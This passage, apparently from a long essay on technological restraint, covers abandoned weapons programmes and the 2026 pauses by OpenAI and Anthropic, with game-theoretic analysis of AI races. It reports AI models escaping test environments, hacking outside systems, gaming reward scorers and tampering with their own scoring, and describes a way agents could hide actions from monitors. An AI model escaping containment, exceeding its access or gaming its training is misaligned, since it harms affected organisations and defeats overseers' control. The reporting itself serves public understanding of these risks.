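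A less flattering explanation is that de Klerk's government found the bombs easier to give up because it did not expect to keep them. It was negotiating an end to white minority rule and must have known that it would probably hand over the country, bombs included, to its opponents. The two explanations are compatible. No South African government since then has tried to build nuclear weapons again.

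*Sweden has long opposed nuclear weapons* (Piesing, 2024) groups both countries with Switzerland and Ukraine among those that abandoned nuclear programmes. Ukraine's case is a warning. It had inherited about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads and agreed in 1994 to send them to Russia in exchange for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have used the warheads immediately, and it might never have managed to maintain them. But the assurances did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine, and they did not protect it.

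### Weather and radioactive dust

Rivals sometimes leave a weapon unbuilt because it would gain them little. Weather warfare is mostly a case of this. Between 1967 and 1972 American aircraft flew about 2,600 missions over Laos and neighbouring areas, seeding clouds to lengthen the monsoon and turn North Vietnamese supply routes to mud. In his Verfassungsblog survey of abandoned technologies, Maas credits treaties with ending these programmes, but the flights stopped in July 1972, nearly five years before the convention banning the hostile use of environmental modification was signed in May 1977. The convention took effect in October 1978.

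Press reports, questions in the Senate and doubts about whether the flights worked probably had more to do with ending them. Monsoon clouds produce rain anyway, so the air force could not show how much rain it had added. By the time the superpowers agreed to ban weather warfare, neither was giving up much. The agreement has held, but this is weak evidence of its strength, because no government is known to have had a weather weapon worth breaking it for. But the value of a weapon can change. In 2012 Vladimir Putin listed "geophysical" and "genetic" weapons among those Russia should develop. Leitenberg notes that genetic weapons would break the germ convention and geophysical ones the weather convention.

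Radioactive dust looked more promising in the 1940s. Scattered over a city or a battlefield, it would make the area uninhabitable without an explosion. Around 1950 the US Army tested this in the Utah desert with tantalum-182, which loses half its radioactivity about every 115 days. A stockpile would have only about 11% of its radioactivity left after a year, so the army would have had to keep replacing it, using reactors that could otherwise make plutonium for bombs. A longer-lived material would keep better but give off its radiation more slowly. Soldiers could also cross contaminated ground and fall ill only later. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout across thousands of square miles of the Pacific, showing that these bombs would contaminate territory anyway.

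The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned the idea of radiological weapons. In 1979 the superpowers submitted a draft treaty against them to the disarmament committee in Geneva. Nobody adopted it, but the weapons stayed unbuilt. Their low value sustained the restraint, as distance had for Japan, and the restraint held well because no government had to trust another.

The same reasoning explains why nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a thousand 10-megaton bombs destroy about ten times as much area as one 10-gigaton bomb with the same total yield. The smaller bombs can also hit a thousand different targets, so a state lost almost nothing by turning down Teller's bomb.

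### Counting the cases

Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states pursued or considered, and says they gave up most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, which leaves 22 to 29 abandoned programmes, or 71% to 76% of the total. That share depends on what counts as a programme, and a state that lost interest in the bomb after a few meetings showed little restraint. Some states had no choice, such as Iraq, whose programme ended with defeat in war and UN inspections after 1991. South Korea and Taiwan stopped largely because the United States, which protected both, insisted. The number of states that freely gave up the bomb despite having a dangerous rival and no protector must be far smaller.

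Maas also thinks that historians miss many cases of restraint. People remember failed arms control and frightening new weapons, but weapons that were never built are mentioned briefly, if at all. Suppose that governments seriously considered 100 weapons, built 60 and gave up 40. Historians who know about all 60 but only 10 of the 40 will think that governments hold back 14% of the time (10 of 70), when the true figure is 40%. These numbers are invented, but the bias is surely real, especially since military research is secret.

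The survey is also biased in the other direction, because someone who sets out to collect cases of restraint will find them. A list of abandoned technologies leaves out those that governments pursued, so its length doesn't show how common restraint is. The nuclear count is more useful than the rest of the survey because it includes both kinds of case. Maas has also described his longer list of candidates as a work in progress, with his own subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was in each case.

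The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not fall directly on that actor. The test rules out much of what this section has described. Germany's decision not to use gas in Normandy fails because retaliatory bombs would have fallen on Germany. South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear bombs probably fails as well. The American decision to give up germ weapons might pass, depending on how much weight Nixon gave to moral objections.

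AI Impacts has investigated three cases, none of them a weapon. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023) lists weapons only among the cases it has not yet studied. The table below gives its estimates of the value at stake.

| Technology | Value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet deliberately) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | opposition from scientists and environmental groups to experiments |
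| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | local protest that grew into national movements, political decisions |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for Covid-19 | ethics boards |

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of these studies, explains how restraint sustains itself. Regulators are blamed when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they tend to refuse. In the United States, safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build, and with fewer being built, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Opponents of geoengineering cite the lack of evidence that it is safe while blocking the experiments that could provide that evidence. Norms among scientists can also weaken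 quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

The main doubt, which appears in the summary itself, is how much any one company or government stood to gain. Society would gain from cleaner air or earlier vaccines, but a single company or government could collect only part of that gain, so the real temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. These cases also involve little rivalry. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 while neighboring France built dozens of reactors, and Italians paid more for electricity as a result but lost no territory. These cases, like that of the Amish, show that people can hold back under economic competition if they accept the cost.

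Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, makes the broadest claim in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She disputes the idea that holding a technology back would be extreme and unheard-of, arguing that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and that the economic forces behind them are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace uses this example of neglect, rather than restraint, only to show that a huge potential benefit does not guarantee that somebody will pursue it.

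Grace lists nuclear energy, genetically modified food, cloning, geoengineering and much medical research as examples of deliberate restraint. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Coordination also doesn't require a world treaty. People mostly avoid doing things that others would find disgusting or strange, and nobody has to enforce this. Such norms work when breaking them brings a modest gain, but they are a less convincing model for rival armies. Grace hedges on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, adding that "maybe these just aren't useful".

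### Were the abandoned weapons any use?

Her aside contains the main objection to all these lists, which is that governments showed good judgement rather than restraint when they turned down weapons that did not work or that their generals did not want. This is true of weather weapons, radioactive dust and Teller's bomb, and largely true of American gas in 1945.

Maas argues that abandoned weapons look hopeless only in hindsight, which is fair but could be used to defend any case on the list. For several weapons, though, evidence from the time counts against the objection that states gave up only what they thought was useless. Hitler's closest associates urged him to use nerve gas, and Ochsner thought it would have worked in Normandy. The Soviet Union would hardly have run dozens of secret germ laboratories for a weapon it thought useless. Sweden worked on nuclear weapons for two decades,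 and South Africa built six.

Some of the restraint was therefore real. But in the cases that survive the objection, the governments that held back could nearly always rely on something else: their own gas, an American nuclear guarantee, their own nuclear weapons, or an enemy that had withdrawn. A defender of the insulation claim can accept all these cases by counting the power to retaliate as insulation. That makes the claim easier to defend but less useful, because most great powers then count as insulated from one another and the claim no longer predicts when they will hold back.

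Genetic alteration of human embryos is the example on Grace's list that fits the claim worst. She points out that almost no country pursues it, even without an explicit agreement, though it might make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. No treaty, protector or threat of retaliation held China back. However, the methods are still risky for the children, and a government that started now would wait some twenty years for any advantage, so no country has yet seen a rival benefit.

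## How AI companies paused in 2026

A company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable of the day, can gain an advantage within weeks if a competitor stops work, unlike a country that edits embryos. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, both stopped some of their work in 2026. They paused training, held back models and halted tests. Most of these pauses lasted a few weeks, and most came after the companies' own models had broken into other people's computers.

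### A pledge that depends on a lead

Anthropic promised to pause long before it did so, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. An October 2024 revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

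Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

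The new rule, in an appendix on competitors, applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to get one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could easily copy, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but not necessarily a delay.

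In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation it gave as its reason for changing the policy. In effect, Anthropic has adopted the insulation claim as company policy. It will hold back while a large lead or its competitors' own caution protects it, and otherwise it will decide at the time. The promise to use a lead for safety also requires clear evidence about what competitors are building in private, so the burden of proof favours carrying on. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

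Anthropic added a check for cases where it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway. It must publish a report comparing itself with those companies, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must approve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still included the appendix on competitors.

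*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, a company that admitted its model had crossed a danger threshold might have had to pause, so it had a motive not to admit it. Any such pledge has that weakness, but this is as much a reason to let outsiders judge the thresholds as to drop the pledge.

Some people doubt that the old policy ever promised a pause regardless of what competitors did. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter pointed out that an earlier explanation of such policies had discussed "escape clauses". Another replied that the same text included a promise to delay development if safeguards weren't ready, and that it would be strange to assume an unwritten exception for when competitors did not delay. The wording PC Gamer quotes has no such exception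 either.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they also got into four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case.

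OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a longer pause. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

The break-in was only one of the triggers. On 7 August OpenAI had decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed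 to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks, and contrasted it with Anthropic's retreat in February.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. By then it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and that the safeguards were good enough to release it if only a small group of testers got the most advanced hacking abilities at first.

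OpenAI also published a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and credits several long-running research projects for the improvement, so the pause can account for only part of it. OpenAI had to stop again less than three weeks later.

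### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then paused training of its most capable models and told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Some of them escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October. It said the pause lasted 11 days, which puts the start at 20 September.

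The pause also helped people outside OpenAI. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February but hadn't released a new version, because nobody knew at the time that it was a security problem. They released one after OpenAI told them that it was.

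It is harder to judge whether OpenAI was ready to restart. The day before it announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that test AI safety, reported on a trial review of OpenAI's systems they had done earlier in the year. They had found a way agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

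On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Just over seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as its example of a model the company was holding back.

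OpenAI also proposed a stricter rule on 28 September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the detailed arguments that airlines and nuclear plants must make, as a goal. When training resumed, OpenAI had not finished the framework for putting the rule into practice.

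### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had slowed down several times before any of its models made the news. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview, which had started to fool its scoring system. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was building training environments (the tasks and scoring programs used in reinforcement learning) faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features.

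An experiment described in the same post suggests that this checking matters. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that its reviewers had found easy to cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did nothing as serious in the same simulations. The company admitted that human reviewers had sometimes approved environments that its automated monitors had flagged, so the spring freeze didn't remove all of them.

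On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and a configuration mistake at an outside testing partner had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar incident in its own tests, with a model called Mythos 5. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

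Both kinds of evaluation and most of the reinforcement learning were running again by 31 August. Some high-risk environments remained on hold until staff could check them by hand or Anthropic had a better monitor for them. The pauses were a response to the break-ins and did not depend on Anthropic's lead over anyone, so the February rule played no visible part in them.

### A delay without an incident

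On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

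Anthropic has postponed training a new AI model and paused the general release of new frontier models. It is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computers that better protect its models from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* adds that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

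In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical software blogger at techtrenches.dev asks how outsiders could know that the pause had happened, since only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when it is ready. He found one piece of outside evidence in a document of 26 October, in which Anthropic, before selling shares to the public, told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month." A false statement in such a document carries legal risk, so he believes that Anthropic did postpone something. He objects that the company presented the delay first as a business risk and then, after selling its shares, as leadership on safety.

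He also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that the six weeks understate what Anthropic is giving up, because it is also moving many researchers away from making models more capable. Both may be right, since a company can sell its current models while slowing the development of later ones.

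The table lists the main pauses in order of their start.

| Company | What stopped | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | changes to training environments | flawed environments | about a month, from April |
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face attack | two weeks |
| OpenAI | its largest planned training run | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | until 28 August |
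| Anthropic | outside cyber evaluations | break-ins during tests | over by 31 August |
| Anthropic | higher-risk training environments | break-ins during tests | several weeks, some longer |
| OpenAI | training of its most capable models | a model reached the internet | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | release of GPT-6.1 Astra | unauthorised behaviour | from 28 September, no end announced by 18 November |
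| Anthropic | pretraining of its next model | no incident | at least six weeks, to January |

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said the summer's work had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitors needed roughly 20% as much computing as the activity they monitored. Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Neither company estimated how much ground it had lost to competitors, and outsiders cannot easily do so.

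Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began. It must have finished the model long before that, so the pause did not cause the release, but OpenAI still faced a competitor's new model while its own training was stopped. In August, both companies were holding back some training. They had not agreed to do so, but the overlap meant that neither could gain much from the other's pause.

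Amodei made the clearest admission of a loss in October, when he wrote that holding back an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos, from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," as quoted by techtrenches.dev. He calls the new six-week delay very substantial too, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But the company may use the time to prepare the run better, so the real loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to the full six weeks. Lost time may also matter more now, since a November METR study cited by UNN found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI.

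Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but a major index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore not useful evidence of how investors viewed the announcement.

These pauses are some evidence against the idea that competition makes holding back impossible, since both companies stopped work they wanted to do while competitors were close behind. However, the strong form of the insulation claim is about lasting restraint, and most of these pauses were over within weeks. The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. A model that breaks into other people's systems can bring lawsuits and investigations, and no company wants to train its next product in an environment the product can escape from. The August and September pauses would probably fail, or only partly pass, the strict test AI Impacts uses, which counts only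 concern about harm to others.

Amodei's proposed and adopted waiting periods are better evidence for the weak form, in which competitors make restraint harder to sustain and so shorter. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a more capable one. Acting alone, Anthropic will wait 14 days, and it exempts work on alignment, security and safety. UNN attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei has called the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

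### Calls to slow down together

The companies' leaders began to talk about slowing down before they announced most of these pauses. According to Park, a reporter for the trade outlet Forkast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast audience on 28 July that his company might need to pace AI development. In August some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing. KTVU's list of incidents shows why the idea had spread beyond these two companies: Meta's and Google's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during security tests.

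In its post of 31 August, Anthropic wrote that a single company can put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, but that stopping a race to the bottom requires companies and governments to coordinate, and outsiders to be able to check that everyone is complying. Anthropic wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this as soon as possible. "Lawful" matters because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law.

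Amodei wrote about the subject in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and again on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The government's response between the two essays was mild. Anthropic and several other companies signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. In the second essay, Amodei asked for much more, including mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. He also wants the law to block the training or release of models above certain capability levels until safety catches up. Such a law would remove the problem Anthropic cited in February, at least among American companies, because a careless competitor would have to stop too. On 30 November OpenAI also called for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*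 (Lotz, 2026).

Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. He adds in a parenthesis that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. As written, this promise is stronger than any in the February policy because it has no exception for competitors. But it appears in an essay, not a policy, and it depends on what the company believes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

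Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the proposals are a step in the right direction but too small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between countries. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

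## What could protect restraint in AI

Distance kept foreign rivals away from Tokugawa Japan for two centuries, and unification stopped its lords from fighting one another. The companies that build AI have neither protection. The leading American developers are only a few months apart, Chinese developers follow close behind, and most of the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks. Four things might offer similar protection for restraint in AI: a lead large enough to allow caution, a national law that binds every domestic rival, control of the chip supply, and an international agreement that inspectors can check. How much protection restraint needs depends on how a competitor would respond to seeing the other side hold back.

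### Why the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argued in a 2026 essay that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, the game people often compare it to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither cheated. In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other does, and a hare otherwise.

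His example is a race between two countries to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The chance of human extinction is 50% if you build it first and 60% if your rival does, because you expect your own side to be more careful. If neither of you rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the ones you and your rival would have imposed.

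Carlsmith doesn't assign numbers to these outcomes. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you, your own victory 1, your rival's victory 0.3 and a shared order 0.65, and each side has an even chance of winning if both rush. The table gives your expected payoff.

| | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slow | 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.12 = 0.31 |

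A country does best by copying its rival. If the rival goes slow, going slow is worth 0.585 and rushing 0.50. If the rival rushes, going slow is worth 0.12 and rushing 0.31. If the rival faces the same payoffs, the outcome is stable whether both go slow or both rush, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Both are almost twice as well off when both go slow as when both rush.

Small changes to the numbers can undo this. If the shared order is worth less than about 0.56 (0.5 divided by 0.9), rushing is the better choice even against a slow rival, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Even if it is worth 0.65, rushing is better unless going slow brings the risk of extinction below about 23%, so two countries that wasted a pause would have a reason to break it. Carlsmith adds that two rushed projects might be more dangerous than one, which could make going slow the only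 sensible choice. With these values, though, the risk when both rush would have to exceed 82% before going slow was the better response to a rushing rival.

You also have to guess what the rival will do. If it goes slow with probability q, you should go slow only when

0.585q + 0.12(1 − q) > 0.5q + 0.31(1 − q),

which means q must be above about 69%. A country that thought its rival was as likely to cheat as not would rush, even though it preferred mutual restraint. An agreement with inspectors could change its mind just by making the rival's behaviour visible, with no penalties at all.

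Carlsmith draws on a similar game by Grace, in which building costs one unit and a player who builds alone takes ten from the other. If either player builds, there is also a chance of a disaster in which everyone loses ten. Grace works out the case where that chance is 50%, and there each player should do what the other does. Her payoffs imply that a player should always build if the chance is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%.

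Both games assume that the players agree about the danger. A government that sees no risk of extinction would expect a payoff of 1 from rushing against a slow rival. It would expect 0.65 from a race between the two, the same as under the shared order, so it would have no reason to sign an agreement. Carlsmith regards such a player as worse than either game allows for, and a real government may fit the description. President Trump has played down the wider worries about AI, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

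### How much time is worth buying

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that opened his campaign, Amodei (2026) gives a rough target of an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities. He thinks this could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. He saw little point in the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the problem.

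Delay has drawbacks too. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, at around 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, he calculates that another year of delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks the first years of delay would easily do this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people alive today, favours a delay of a few years at most. So anything that protects restraint would need to last at least a year, and probably several.

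### A lead to spend

A developer that is far enough ahead can stop, work on safety and start again before anyone passes it. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead", and Anthropic's February policy depends on it. The pause doesn't need anyone else's consent, but it can last only as long as the lead does. The research group Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, have estimated the length of the lead, and the ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* builds on their work.

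| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open models with best models overall | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk | Chinese models with American ones, by release date | about 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | the same, counting unreleased American models | about 9 months |
| IFP | what the American advantage in computing power should produce | about 13 months |

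Open models are models anyone can download. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's figure because American companies often hold their best models back for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Amodei gives a similar estimate, saying that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If Chinese developers kept going at the American pace, most of these leads would run out before Amodei's year was up.

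But Chinese developers might not keep that pace if the Americans slowed down. IFP calculates that America's top labs have about 16 times as much computing power as China's, which ought to put them 13 months ahead, and that China makes up half of that lead through distillation, or training its own models on the answers of American ones. Chinese labs also learn from published research and buy training data months after American labs do, at a fraction of the price. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. If American companies delayed the release of new models by an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might not shrink at all.

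Delaying releases wouldn't protect anyone from accidents during internal tests, though, such as the Hugging Face attack. If American labs slowed development itself, they would lose part of their lead, because Chinese labs could still learn from models already on sale. But ChinaTalk doubts that the American labs would lose all of it, because each step forward in AI takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, each accounts for a little over three of IFP's 13 months. American labs that gave up half their computing power would then lose about a quarter of that lead.

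A single company has much less room to slow down, because its nearest competitors are American. If it used a nine-month lead over China to work on safety, it would fall behind several of them. Carlsmith also points out that companies racing to build a lead they intend to use later leave everyone with less time.

The lead over China may be easier to defend than it was. Anthropic says that hiding its models' reasoning, along with other measures, has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. ChinaTalk doubts that this will be enough, since resellers in China offer access through foreign accounts and users can still see a coding model's actions. In July, Anthropic was urging tighter export controls because, it said, Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The company profits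 from such controls, which is a reason to check its figures, although IFP also estimates that distillation plays a large role.

### One law for every company

National regulation is the closest equivalent to Japan's unification, because an authority above all the rivals makes it safe for each of them to hold back. In the version Carlsmith favours, a company would have to submit a safety case before each dangerous step, and it would be illegal to proceed without a neutral body's approval. The regulator wouldn't build AI, just as aviation authorities certify planes but don't make them. Companies could still compete and keep their secrets from one another. Carlsmith is more optimistic about this than about any international scheme, because governments exist partly to solve problems that private competitors cannot.

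The waiting period in Amodei's proposed law would also slow AI development. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, in a passage Gupta quotes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Waits of 60 to 90 days for each of four generations of models would add eight months to a year of delay, if companies couldn't use the waits to prepare the next step. He also proposes a government block on training, which would have no fixed time limit.

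At the start of December 2026 the United States had no such law, only the voluntary White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. Neither step limits how fast companies may develop AI. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was putting off its next training run. Amodei argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

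A law could fail in practice too. Mowshowitz suspects that a reluctant company could satisfy any reporting rule on paper. He also says that the developers who promised outside evaluators the same access as employees have not fully kept that promise, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* says that sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made an AI safety law more likely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei and permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

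An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. If ChinaTalk is right about how much they depend on American progress, the United States could still regulate AI for some time without an agreement with China. Otherwise, it would need a way to slow Chinese companies down.

### The chip supply

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Carlsmith names ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. The data centres that house the chips also need so much power and construction that they are hard to hide. A government with influence over these suppliers could decide who gets chips, and with some further engineering it could track where the chips are and how much computing they do.

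The United States already does some of this. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under an export licence, and new American rules restrict renting better chips in data centres abroad, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten the controls. He argues that they would give America "the best of both worlds" when combined with regulation at home, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

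However, the controls work only on hardware, and developers keep learning to do more with less of it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Suppose the leader stops, while a rival with a fraction f of its computing power keeps improving its methods. If the halving time is h, the rival catches up after

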